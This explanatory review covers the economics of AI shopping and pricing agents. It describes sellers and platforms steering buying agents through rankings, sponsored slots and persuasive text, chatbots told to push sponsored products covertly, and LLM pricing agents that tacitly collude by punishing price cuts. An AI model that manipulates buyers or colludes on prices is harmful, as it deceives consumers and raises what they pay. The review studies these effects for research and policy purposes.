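The figure for the platform learning alone is also doubtful. The sellers in that condition never bid, so the platform earned nothing from any ranking and couldn't learn which one earned the most. The 27% harm must come from the platform drifting among settings that all earned zero. If it had kept ranking by quality, adding the separate effects would have predicted a 9.6% gain instead of a 17.4% loss. The interaction between ranking and text is real within the model, but its measured size depends on this arbitrary result.

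### The platform as gatekeeper

Affonso calls the platform a gatekeeper because its ranking determines whether the sellers' manipulation helps or harms buyers. Affonso tested this in a simulation that fixed the ranking's weight on bids and let only the sellers learn. At weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, the sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 7 to 9%. At a weight of 1, where quality no longer affected the ranking, their learning lowered consumer surplus by 69.2%.

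The 69.2% loss is larger than the 37.1% loss in the main experiment because the two figures come from different comparisons. The 37.1% is the loss in a market where everyone learns, compared with the fair market. The platform could change its ranking in that experiment, and its weight on bids averaged about 0.7. The 69.2% is the loss due to the sellers when the platform always ranks by bids alone. The paper doesn't state the baseline for this second figure. If it is also the fair market, surplus would be about 0.093, less than half of the 0.191 in the main experiment.

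Affonso concludes that any weight on quality seems to be enough to protect buyers, but the simulation's prices make this conclusion unreliable. A seller that makes the lower bid pays 0.30 for each sale it wins. The three worst sellers earn less than that on a sale, so they would lose money by paying for a higher place in the ranking. The platform's income in the main experiment also implies that at least 82% of sales went to sellers that had bid nothing.

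A weight of 0.67 on bids could have been harmful if bids had been cheaper, because at that weight the worst product with the lower bid outranks the best product with no bid. The lack of harm seems to be due to sellers not bidding, so it is weak evidence of how much weight on bids is safe.

If nobody bids when the weight is 1, every product has the same ranking score, so the order depends on how the program breaks ties. Ranking the products from worst to best would lower surplus by about 73% if all sellers manipulated fully and the best product kept its badge. Tie-breaking may therefore explain much of the 69.2%.

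In the formula, persuasive text adds most to whatever the platform puts first, whether or not bids determine the ranking. The University of Washington's *When AI Algorithms Conspire* also describes a simulation in which the platform's goals affect the prices that sellers' algorithms reach. Xingchen Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that regulators shouldn't look only at the teams that write pricing algorithms.

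### How well the formula represents a real agent

The simulated agent is much less sensitive to price than real ones. Its bonus for the first three places offsets a price difference of 3.0, which is at least six times the price of any product in the simulation. In ACES, the top row was worth at most 113% of a product's price. Buecheler and colleagues found smaller effects in their two-product test. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that responded strongly to price and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, though over 80% for two small models that largely ignored price.

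Their test isn't directly comparable, since being second of two is less of a disadvantage than being fifth of six. But position effects were also modest in the search-order test by Bansal and colleagues, except with the small model Qwen3 4B, which picked the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time. With that model, a restaurant that paid the platform for first place would have been picked less often than the one in third.

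The formula also implies that an unbiased agent would barely help buyers. Without bonuses, the agent would choose the best of the six products 17.1% of the time and the worst 16.2%. Consumer surplus would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 in the market where everyone exploits the biased agent. Position bias helps buyers in the fair market because it steers a nearly indifferent agent towards the best product.

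Affonso reports that the harm almost disappears when the agent has no biases, but that test compares the unbiased agent with its own low baseline. Real models can be much better at judging quality, as Gemini was in ACES.

The result holds under many changes to the simulation. It appears with 4 to 36 sellers and with several other learning methods. But all these versions use the same kind of formula, so they can't show whether a real agent behaves that way.

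How the platform makes money matters more. In the main simulation, it earns only from bids, while many marketplaces also take a share of each sale. Adding a 10% commission reduced the joint harm from 37.1% to 14.3%, and a 20% commission reduced it to 10.0%. Affonso attributes this to sellers' thinner margins. Another likely reason is that better products cost more in the simulation, so the platform earns a larger commission when it sells them.

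Human oversight also reduces the harm, which fell to 15.1% when simulated shoppers overrode half of the agent's choices. Broderick reported that real shoppers reject most AI suggestions, but this may not give them more protection. The simulated shoppers always replaced a rejected choice with the best product, and real shoppers may not know which one that is.

### Live agents in shops that steer them

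Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the model or repeated it with live agents. The closest test of the platform's side is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which built nine simulated marketplaces and had real models shop in them. Each request had exactly one best product, such as the lightest laptop under a maximum price.

The agents shopped in two versions of each marketplace, with the same products and facts. One version was neutral, and the other steered agents towards a random set of products that never included the best one. The steering used eight common practices, including sponsored placement, biased rankings, badges and fees that appear late.

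Across five model families, the agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the other. The researchers also turned on one practice at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the main comparison, on 20 general shopping tasks.

| Practice turned on | Best product bought |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| Biased ranking | 75.0% |
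| Extra costs shown late | 83.3% |
| All eight practices | 51.7% |

Visibility explains only part of this. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. In its normal place, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 shopping runs but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, the agent opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. The prominent position probably caused the increase, since the "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product in ACES.

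More reasoning helped in small shops. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 90.0% of the time despite all eight practices. In a shop with 2,112 products, the model at the same setting succeeded in 90.0% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs. It stopped on the first of 88 result pages every time.

These results support the claim that a platform can redirect even a capable agent without giving it false information. They don't show whether sellers' text makes the harm worse, because the sellers never change their listings and the platform doesn't learn. The steering was also designed to exclude the best product, whereas a real platform might sometimes promote it.

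### Is this collusion?

"Aligned incentives" would describe this behavior more accurately than "tacit collusion." Economists usually reserve the latter term for rivals who keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. The platform and sellers in Affonso's paper don't compete with each other, and according to the paper, no punishment is needed because nobody is tempted to defect.

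Even that phrase overstates how much the sellers gain. For most of them, the result is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a successful cartel. When everyone learned, the platform's income rose from zero to 0.027 per round, but the sellers' combined profit fell from 0.326 to 0.256. The best seller lost 41% of its profit, while the worst seller's profit more than tripled.

The name matters because competition law in the United States and the European Union focuses on agreements. Affonso argues that the law would therefore miss harm that arises when each party separately pursues its own profit.

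A vertical agreement is easier to identify than a ranking that simply earns more when it favours certain products, because investigators have a contract to examine. In 2018, for example, Apple gave Amazon privileged access to its products, and Amazon restricted outside sellers of them. *Demand Steering and Market Selection* (Li and Shakhgildyan, 2026), a preliminary draft, found that the number of sellers in the iPad market then fell by nearly 90% and the number of products by more than half. The sellers' departure alone didn't raise prices.

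### Paid placement in AI shopping services

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, according to Stacker's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026). *LLMAdBench* (2026), citing OpenAI and Perplexity, describes an approach that leaves the AI's answer unchanged and adds a separate, matching ad. If the services keep to this, advertisers can pay to appear beside the recommendation but not to change it.

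*Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company KampaignLab, reports that ads appeared on 29.45% of commercial queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, and on 25.94% in ChatGPT. The answers didn't cite 88% of the advertisers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that shopping ads in Google's AI answers are concentrated in clothing and electronics.

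The separation between sponsored and unpaid products may not last. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an apparent test that mixed the two under a heading that could read "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about search engines for a living, couldn't tell from screenshots whether the "All products" group was sponsored.

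Affonso's model leaves out the earlier step in which the platform selects the products that reach the agent. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT's shopping results increasingly come from "feed-integrated" sources. A product feed is a file of listings that a shop supplies to a platform. A wristband missing from the feeds may lose its chance of a sale before ranking begins.

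Money can also influence an AI's answer through the pages it cites. Rijo (2026), in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, reports that 25.4% of the cited pages disclosed affiliate links or other paid ties. The study's author sells article placements and so benefits if businesses believe that such pages influence AI.

A platform that runs the assistant can influence buyers more directly by having it argue for a sponsored product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this in the e-book experiments mentioned earlier. They made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

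| How the service promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

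Position had little effect on these people, although it strongly affected the agents in *CAVEAT*. When a person makes the final choice, the assistant's wording may matter more than the order of its suggestions. Labels didn't help much either, since the difference between 61.2% and 55.5% could be chance.

A platform can steer a shopper through the questions its assistant asks, even if it promotes nothing in the ranking or the answer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes an assistant that asks only about features on which a sponsored product does well. If a sponsored wristband has a long battery life but can't go underwater, the assistant asks how often the user wants to charge it and never mentions swimming. An honest recommendation based on the user's truthful answers can still be wrong.

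Users can sometimes counter a biased assistant. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the bias in all of them. This kind of remedy didn't work when the sponsored products were harmful.

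## How sellers set prices when agents do the comparing

Sellers can also win an agent's choice by charging less, so agents that compare many offers should make products cheaper. Suppose two sellers each make the same wristband for $40 and charge $60. If every agent finds the cheaper offer, either seller can take the whole market by charging $59. The other then charges $58, and the undercutting stops only when the price is close to $40. Human shoppers put less pressure on sellers because their time and attention are limited, while an agent can compare thousands of options, as MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out. (The IDE is the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy.)

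The agents tested so far are much less sensitive to price than this. In ACES, a 1% price rise reduced a small seller's sales by about 1.6 to 2.2%. If that sensitivity, ε, stays the same at every price, the most profitable price is the seller's cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). For a wristband that costs $40 to make, that price is between $73 and $107. Persuasive text, which Buecheler and colleagues compare to a hidden discount, also weakens the pressure to cut prices.

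### Why cheap search may not mean low prices

In 1971, the economist Peter Diamond showed that even a small search cost can undo price competition. Suppose shoppers learn a shop's price only by checking it, and each further check costs them $2 of time. If every shop charges $60, one of them can charge $61 and keep the shoppers who have already reached it, because looking elsewhere would cost more than it saves. The others can do the same, so the price climbs to the level a monopolist would choose. A search cost of two cents eventually leads to the same price. Shops have to compete on price when shoppers see several prices at once, as an agent does when it reads a page of listings. An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives loses the benefit of that comparison.

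Sellers can also make prices hard to compare. Gabaix and Laibson explained in 2006 why competition may not remove hidden fees. Suppose a wristband that costs the seller $40 is sold for $30 plus a $20 fee that half of customers know how to avoid. The seller receives $40 on average and breaks even. A rival charging $40 with no hidden fee attracts nobody, because informed customers already pay only $30 and the others don't notice the fee.

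AI assistants could make this worse for people without one. If assistants help half of the fee payers avoid the fee, it brings in only $5 per customer, and the seller has to raise the advertised price to $35. Anyone who still pays the fee then pays $55 in total instead of $50. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tests this prediction in a simulation described below.

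Experiments with people show why sellers reveal fees late. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready online shops are for agents, cites a field experiment in which revealing fees late led people to buy more and choose better-quality products. In another experiment, people who had chosen a product based on a low base price tended to stick with it after seeing the full price. An agent with a fixed budget can instead follow an instruction to stop whenever it can't work out the total price.

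### An accurate shortlist can leave a buyer worse off

Guo and colleagues model a market in which prices are clear but buyers compare products badly. Three sellers offer products A, B and C, in descending order of quality. Without AI, buyers see only the two products that a shop carries, and AI adds the third to the options. An assistant shows each buyer the two that suit them best, while an agent picks the best match itself.

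Buyers who compare two products give too much weight to whichever attribute differs more in proportion. In every outcome the paper solves, that attribute is price. A buyer then judges a product by

*w*θ*q* − *p*,

where *q* is its quality, *p* is its price and θ is how much the buyer cares about quality. The weight *w* is between 0.5 and 1, and at 1 there is no distortion. The buyer's true surplus is θ*q* − *p*. Each seller sets one price for everyone, knowing how buyers will choose.

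The table applies the paper's formulas to a shop that carries wristbands A and C. Wristband A has a quality of 200, B has 120 and C has 100. Buyers' values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 2, *w* is 0.65, and production costs nothing. The buyer in the table has a θ of 0.9.

| | Worth to this buyer | Price without AI | Price with assistant | Price with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | $74.29 | $55.32 | $85.11 |
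| B | $108 | – | $6.64 | $10.21 |
| C | $90 | $18.57 | $2.77 | $4.26 |
| **Product bought** | | A | B | B |
| **Buyer's true surplus** | | $105.71 | $101.36 | $97.79 |

Without AI, the buyer treats A as worth 0.65 × $180 = $117 and C as worth $58.50. After subtracting the prices, A looks about $3 better than C. With AI, the assistant recommends A and B, correctly ranking A first. A is $19 cheaper than before, but B is so cheap that it looks about $2 better than A. The buyer switches to B and ends up $4.35 worse off than without AI. Choosing A would have given the buyer a surplus of $124.68.

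Guo and colleagues call this the *alignment paradox*. The assistant ranks the products by the buyer's true interests, but the resulting comparison leads the buyer to a worse purchase. About 4% of buyers in this example lose this way, although average surplus rises from $132 to $150. At the same prices, a shortlist of A and C would have led this buyer to choose A. An assistant that planned its shortlists this way would also change what sellers charge, and Guo and colleagues leave that case for later work.

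The agent avoids the distorted comparison, but this buyer does even worse with the agent. It correctly picks B, because A now costs $85.11. Sellers can charge more for quality when an agent gives it full weight than when buyers undervalue it. In this example, every buyer gets the same product with either the agent or the assistant, but pays 35% less with the assistant. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the economics, describes a related result by Dai and Koh that AI choices departing from people's preferences can lower market prices.

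### When an assistant softens competition

When the shop carries A and C, the assistant lowers both prices in every outcome the paper solves. The result can differ when the shop carries A and B and the assistant adds C, the basic product. The next table uses qualities of 350, 200 and 50, and a stronger distortion, with *w* at 0.5.

| | Without AI | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of A | $87.50 | $89.31 | $172.22 |
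| Price of B | $25.00 | $28.63 | $44.44 |
| Price of C | – | $3.44 | $5.56 |
| Average surplus per buyer | $262.50 | $261.22 | $207.66 |

The assistant shows B to everyone, next to A for buyers who care more about quality and next to C for thriftier buyers. But B's seller can set only one price. To win some of the thrifty buyers from C, it would have to cut that price to about $23. It would then earn less from the other buyers, and its total profit would be about 4% lower than at $28.63. It therefore leaves the thrifty buyers to C and charges more than it did before C arrived, which lets A's seller raise its price too.

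With the agent, A costs almost twice as much as without AI. This increase depends entirely on the assumption that unaided shoppers give quality only half its proper weight. If they gave it full weight, A would cost $175 and B $50 without AI, and the agent would lower both prices. How much real shoppers underweight quality therefore matters more here than how well the AI chooses.

Guo and colleagues chose a range for *w* that fits earlier laboratory estimates, but they didn't measure it in AI shopping. They also assume that the AI has perfect information about each buyer's tastes and never makes a mistake, unlike the agents in ACES. In the outcomes they solve for, a shop that earns a commission makes at least as much from the agent as from the assistant.

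### The same total through different fees

Buyers may also have to work out the price. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) studies two sellers of subscriptions. The total price combines a set-up charge, a monthly fee, a charge for heavy use and sometimes a credit. Each seller adds a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and chooses whether to describe the fees directly, with the clauses in a different order, or in annual and per-100-unit figures that the buyer has to convert. The choice of description doesn't change the total.

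The buyer is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Ning tested it on all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices in each of 48 scenarios, showing it the two offers in both orders. In one version, the model wrote the arithmetic for a calculator, which computed the totals and chose the better offer. In another, the model received the correct totals and chose the offer itself.

Ning then used these choices to estimate each seller's profit in every combination. Ning used the profits to calculate a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern in which the sellers' choices may be linked and neither seller would gain by departing from it alone. If there were several, Ning took the worst one for buyers. The amounts in the table are in the simulation's own currency.

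| Buyer | Chose the best option | Average surplus, all combinations equally common | Surplus after sellers respond | Sellers' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, short reasoning | 32.99% | −2.39 | −31.00 | 89.75 |
| Model alone, longer reasoning | 57.92% | 15.30 | −1.12 | 53.29 |
| Model with calculator | 84.00% | 31.90 | 32.92 | 49.43 |
| Model given correct totals | 68.57% | 26.89 | 53.06 | 34.92 |

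The calculator made the buyer more accurate and better off when every combination was equally common. Once sellers could respond, the buyer did better with the correct totals, because sellers then had a reason to drop their markups.

Ning's estimates for one situation, in which the rival charges a markup of 4 and reorders its clauses, show why. Against the calculator buyer, a seller that did the same earned a profit of 28.23. Its profit fell to 17.73 if it kept the markup but described its fees directly, and to 20.40 if it kept the reordered clauses but dropped the markup. When the buyer had the correct totals and the seller described its fees directly, dropping the markup raised the seller's profit from 31.87 to 34.20.

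The calculator's arithmetic was reliable, but the model sometimes entered the wrong figures. In one scenario, the first subscription was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.80, while the second was worth 348 and cost 288. The model left out some charges and calculated costs of 129 and 162, so the calculator chose the second offer, for a surplus of 60 instead of 121.20. If a buyer always calculated totals correctly, changing an offer's description would never win a sale, so sellers would have no reason to pay for a complicated one.

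Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of mistakes. Suppose three options would give a buyer a surplus of 100, 99 and 0. A buyer who picks the best option 90% of the time and the worst otherwise gets 90 on average, while one who picks the best 80% of the time and the second best otherwise gets 99.8. In Ning's experiment, though, the calculator buyer's mistakes also cost less when every combination was equally common, so the reversal must come from the sellers' response.

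More reasoning didn't solve the problem. With a much higher reasoning limit, the model alone chose the best option 86.93% of the time on 12 of the scenarios. But its surplus after the sellers responded could still be as low as −4.25, compared with 18.14 for the calculator and 32.92 for the correct totals.

The reversal is uncertain. Ning originally estimated the advantage of correct totals at 20.14, but it ranged from −13.32 to 33.77 when Ning repeatedly resampled the 48 scenarios and solved the market again. About 14.5 of the 20.14 came out of sellers' profits, so most of it was a transfer to buyers, not new value. The experiment also supplied the correct totals for free and without errors, which a real service might not manage.

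### Do buying agents lower prices?

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, distinguish between making it easier to check a seller and making each check more thorough. In their model, when the sellers that buyers still consider are all of the same type, easier checks never lower consumer surplus, but more thorough checks sometimes do.

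Suppose two caterers are free on the day of a party. If the customer's agent asks only about the date, the caterers have to compete on price. If it also asks about a guest's allergy and only one caterer can accommodate it, that caterer has no rival and can charge more. The customer avoids an unsuitable meal, but the higher price may outweigh that benefit. Lucier and colleagues prove that such markets can exist, but don't estimate how common they are.

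The field evidence covers only what individual shoppers save. Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment by Lu and colleagues (2025) on an online marketplace, where a shopping tool showed people the full price from the start. The tool prevented most of the overspending caused by fees added late. Nobody seems to have measured how prices in a real market changed as buying agents spread. Agents still place well below 1% of orders, so any effect would be hard to detect.

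Huang and Xiao simulated the sellers' response in a car rental market with six AI sellers and 200 AI renters. A car cost the seller $80 a day but rented for about $70. Sellers made up the difference with a refuelling fee of up to $15 and a pre-ticked extra of up to $12. Half the renters received an assistant that could cancel the extra online, though only the renter could refuel the car. The researchers ran each market twice, once with fixed terms and once with terms the sellers could change.

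When sellers' terms were fixed, renters with an assistant saved $13.70 a day. When sellers could respond, they raised the advertised daily rate by about $4.40 and cut their fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Of that $8.70, $5.00 came from lower total bills and $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken taxis for $120. Anyone tracking only advertised prices would therefore wrongly conclude that assistants had made renting more expensive.

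Renters without an assistant paid $0.38 a day more, with a plausible range from about $0.60 less to $1.30 more. A simpler simulation, in which sellers followed fixed rules, had predicted that these renters would pay $3.60 more. The AI sellers raised their rates by less than predicted, and when one dropped a fee, it did so for all renters.

These renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while fewer than 1% of real online shoppers open a licence agreement. Even so, without an assistant they cancelled the unwanted extra in time in only 36% of cases, compared with 97% with one. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the assisted rate dropped to at most 13%.

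All these models also assume that a seller charges every buyer the same price. Easier comparison would help buyers less if sellers set personal prices using what they learn from a buying agent's questions, as the experiment by Alavi and Nozari suggests they could.

The result also depended on which AI model the sellers used. When Huang and Xiao replaced only that model, the share of cases in which a seller charged no fees rose from 19% to 87%.

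## How sellers' pricing agents come to keep prices high

The two wristband sellers who undercut each other from $60 down to cost considered only the next sale. Sellers who expect to keep competing may choose not to cut prices, because a cut could start a price war that loses them more money than the cut brings in. This is tacit collusion in its usual sense, and it requires no agreement or communication. Pricing software can also collude this way, and it is already common. In a sample of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, more than a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

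### A price cut pays only once

That figure comes from a study cited by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who built the simulated market that most later experiments copy. Each shopper buys from one seller or buys nothing. Under the softmax rule described earlier, the share of shoppers who choose seller *i* out of *n* is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / (exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − pₙ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)).

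Here *p* is a price, *a* is the products' quality, *a*₀ is the value of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products are. When μ is small, a seller can win many shoppers with a slightly lower price. The standard settings are a = 2, a₀ = 0, μ = 0.25 and a production cost of 1. Multiplying every amount of money by 40 gives a market for wristbands that cost $40 to make. The table shows what two sellers would earn from 1,000 shoppers a month.

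| | Prices | Monthly profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge what a monopolist would | $77, $77 | $13,500, $13,500 |
| One undercuts the other | $66.50, $77 | $16,500, $8,000 |
| Both charge the competitive price | $59, $59 | $8,900, $8,900 |

A seller who undercuts the $77 price gains $3,000 in the first month. If the rival then charges $59 permanently, the seller earns $4,600 less in every later month than it would have at $77. By the same calculation as for manipulation, keeping the price at $77 is worthwhile if the seller's discount factor is at least 3.0/7.6, or about 0.39. With four sellers in the same model, the threshold is about 0.56. At $77, 27% of shoppers buy nothing, compared with 6% at $59.

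Buying agents that always found the cheapest offer wouldn't necessarily prevent high prices, because they would increase both the gain from undercutting and the loss from the price war that followed. With two sellers, one that undercut slightly would win the whole market and double its profit for a month, then earn nothing during the price war. Keeping prices high would be at least as profitable if each seller valued next month's profit at least half as much as this month's, a condition an established firm could easily meet.

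### How Q-learning finds high prices

The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that a program would discover them. Calvano and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the platform and sellers used in Affonso's simulation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and a column for every price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that will follow from choosing that price in that situation, with future profit counting for less. In every round the program does the following:

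1. It finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens.
3. It observes its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the cell it used and leaves all the others alone.

The update is

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation),

where α is the learning rate and δ the discount factor. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the program estimates that cutting its price from $77 is worth 270, in thousands of dollars. It tries the cut and earns 16.5. But the rival tends to retaliate in the situation that follows, so the best estimate there is only 240. The new estimate for the cut is 0.85 × 270 + 0.15 × (16.5 + 0.95 × 240), or about 266. The cut brought in more money than usual, and the program still became less likely to repeat it.

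Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. The programs started with no information about demand and couldn't communicate. They typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one.

The researchers measured the result with a *profit-gain index*:

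Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under one-round competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a full cartel would. If each wristband seller makes $12,600 a month, the index is (12.6 − 8.9)/(13.5 − 8.9), or about 0.8. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the experiment in another programming language and found values of 0.7 to 0.9. In the original experiment, the index fell as sellers were added but remained substantial with three or four.

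To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single round, then let both choose freely again. The other program cut its price too, and after a short price war both gradually returned to their old prices. Schildknecht found the same pattern.

The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price once an hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. The programs began to raise prices much earlier, but this kind of program learns so slowly that it is unlikely to be a threat on its own.

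### Collusion or faulty learning?

High prices don't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues reserve the word for a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. They contrast their results with an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Firms with a memory held back output, which raised prices, but firms that had no memory and cared only about immediate profit held back even more. A firm without a memory can't punish anyone, so those firms had probably just failed to learn what was best for them.

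Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (*Artificial Collusion*, *Management Science*) raise the same doubt about later experiments, arguing that programs can get stuck at high prices because they explore too little. A program that rarely tries a price cut may never learn that the cut would raise its profit. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the program's design also matters, especially whether it learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices.

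The forced price cut is the best answer to these critics, because there is no obvious reason why a program that was merely stuck would retaliate and then return to a high price. But it reveals little about programs built in other ways. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had ended near the competitive price, while two UCB programs stayed close to the highest price allowed. Because UCB learns only from its own profit and never looks at the rival's price, those high prices look more like the result of faulty learning than of a threat of punishment.

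Shoppers pay too much in either case, but the distinction affects how long high prices would last. A firm would soon replace a program that was losing it money, whereas it has a strong incentive to keep one that colludes well.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Field evidence can show what happens to prices when competitors start using pricing programs, though it can't reveal the programs' strategies. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopted the software may also have differed from the rest in other ways, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters, which an individual station doesn't control, to isolate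 the software's effect.

Margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby. An earlier working paper by Assad puts the average increase at 9%. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

This pattern is hard to explain without weaker competition. If the software only predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained from it, and so should a station whose only rival didn't have it. Prices for drivers rose by less than 28%, because the margin is only part of the price. A station with a margin of 8 cents a litre would have charged about 2 cents more. The study infers which stations adopted the software instead of observing it, and it can't show whether the programs punished price cuts or kept margins high in some other way.

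### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without first practising for 500,000 rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the agent's production cost, a price ceiling, prices and results from the last 100 rounds, and the agent's own earlier notes. The prompt left out the demand formula, any mention of collusion or retaliation, and the fact that the rival was a computer.

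The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the agent to focus on long-run profit. In one, they also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to explore and pointed out that pricing below the rival would sell more units. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were higher with the prompt about protecting profitability. With that prompt, combined profits came close to a monopolist's, and some prices went above the monopoly price.

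Agents with this prompt also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. Such notes may not reflect what drives a model's choices, so Fish and colleagues tested their effect. They reset a finished run to an earlier round, replaced the agent's notes with a warning about price wars taken from another run, and let the agent choose its price again. It set a substantially higher one. Across all the runs, agents also tended to charge less after a rival charged less, and the effect faded over several rounds, as it would if they were punishing price cuts.

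A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, with random changes in demand, and when the two sellers use different pricing agents. In another two-seller simulation, by Neves and Bussmann (Stanford Computational Antitrust, 2026), language models kept prices above the competitive level without being told to.

The size of the effect varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt about protecting profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording of the prompt therefore affected prices in this model too, but prices were not high under both prompts as they had been in the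 original experiment.

### When sellers' agents differ

In most of these experiments, copies of one model compete with each other. Real competitors may buy different software, give it different goals or have different data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) tests whether collusion survives such differences. It uses a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, runs each condition ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, and repeats the main tests with GPT-5-mini.

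Their theory predicts that it often won't. If one seller notices a rival's price cut only some of the time, the rival risks less by cutting. In the wristband example, a seller whose rival notices one cut in four needs a discount factor of 0.72 to keep its price up, instead of 0.39. A seller told to care only about the current round has no reason to keep its price up.

The next table shows how far the average price rose above the competitive level. The index values come from the demand formula, assuming both sellers charged that average price.

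| The two sellers | DeepSeek-R1: price rise | DeepSeek-R1: index | GPT-5-mini: price rise | GPT-5-mini: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% | 0.91 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% | 0.49 | 36% | 0.96 |
| One can't see the rival's past prices | 7% | 0.36 | 42% | 0.83 |

With DeepSeek-R1, differences between the sellers cut both prices and profits, as Keppo and colleagues predicted. GPT-5-mini's prices also fell, which they conclude is the same pattern, but its profits rose. Without those differences, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged well above the monopoly price, which is only 31% above the competitive price. They drove most shoppers away and earned little more than competing sellers would. When the agents differed, their prices fell towards the monopoly price, so they earned more from colluding, and shoppers still paid more than a monopolist would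 have charged.

The paper's figures for larger markets also need correcting. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column below uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Published price rise | Corrected price rise |
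|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size, although the agents may have settled on it because it is a round number. Five sellers never reached a stable price, which the researchers take as a sign that collusion had broken down. But their prices were still about 15% above the competitive level, even though the published average for that market uses only the lowest price in the final round of each run.

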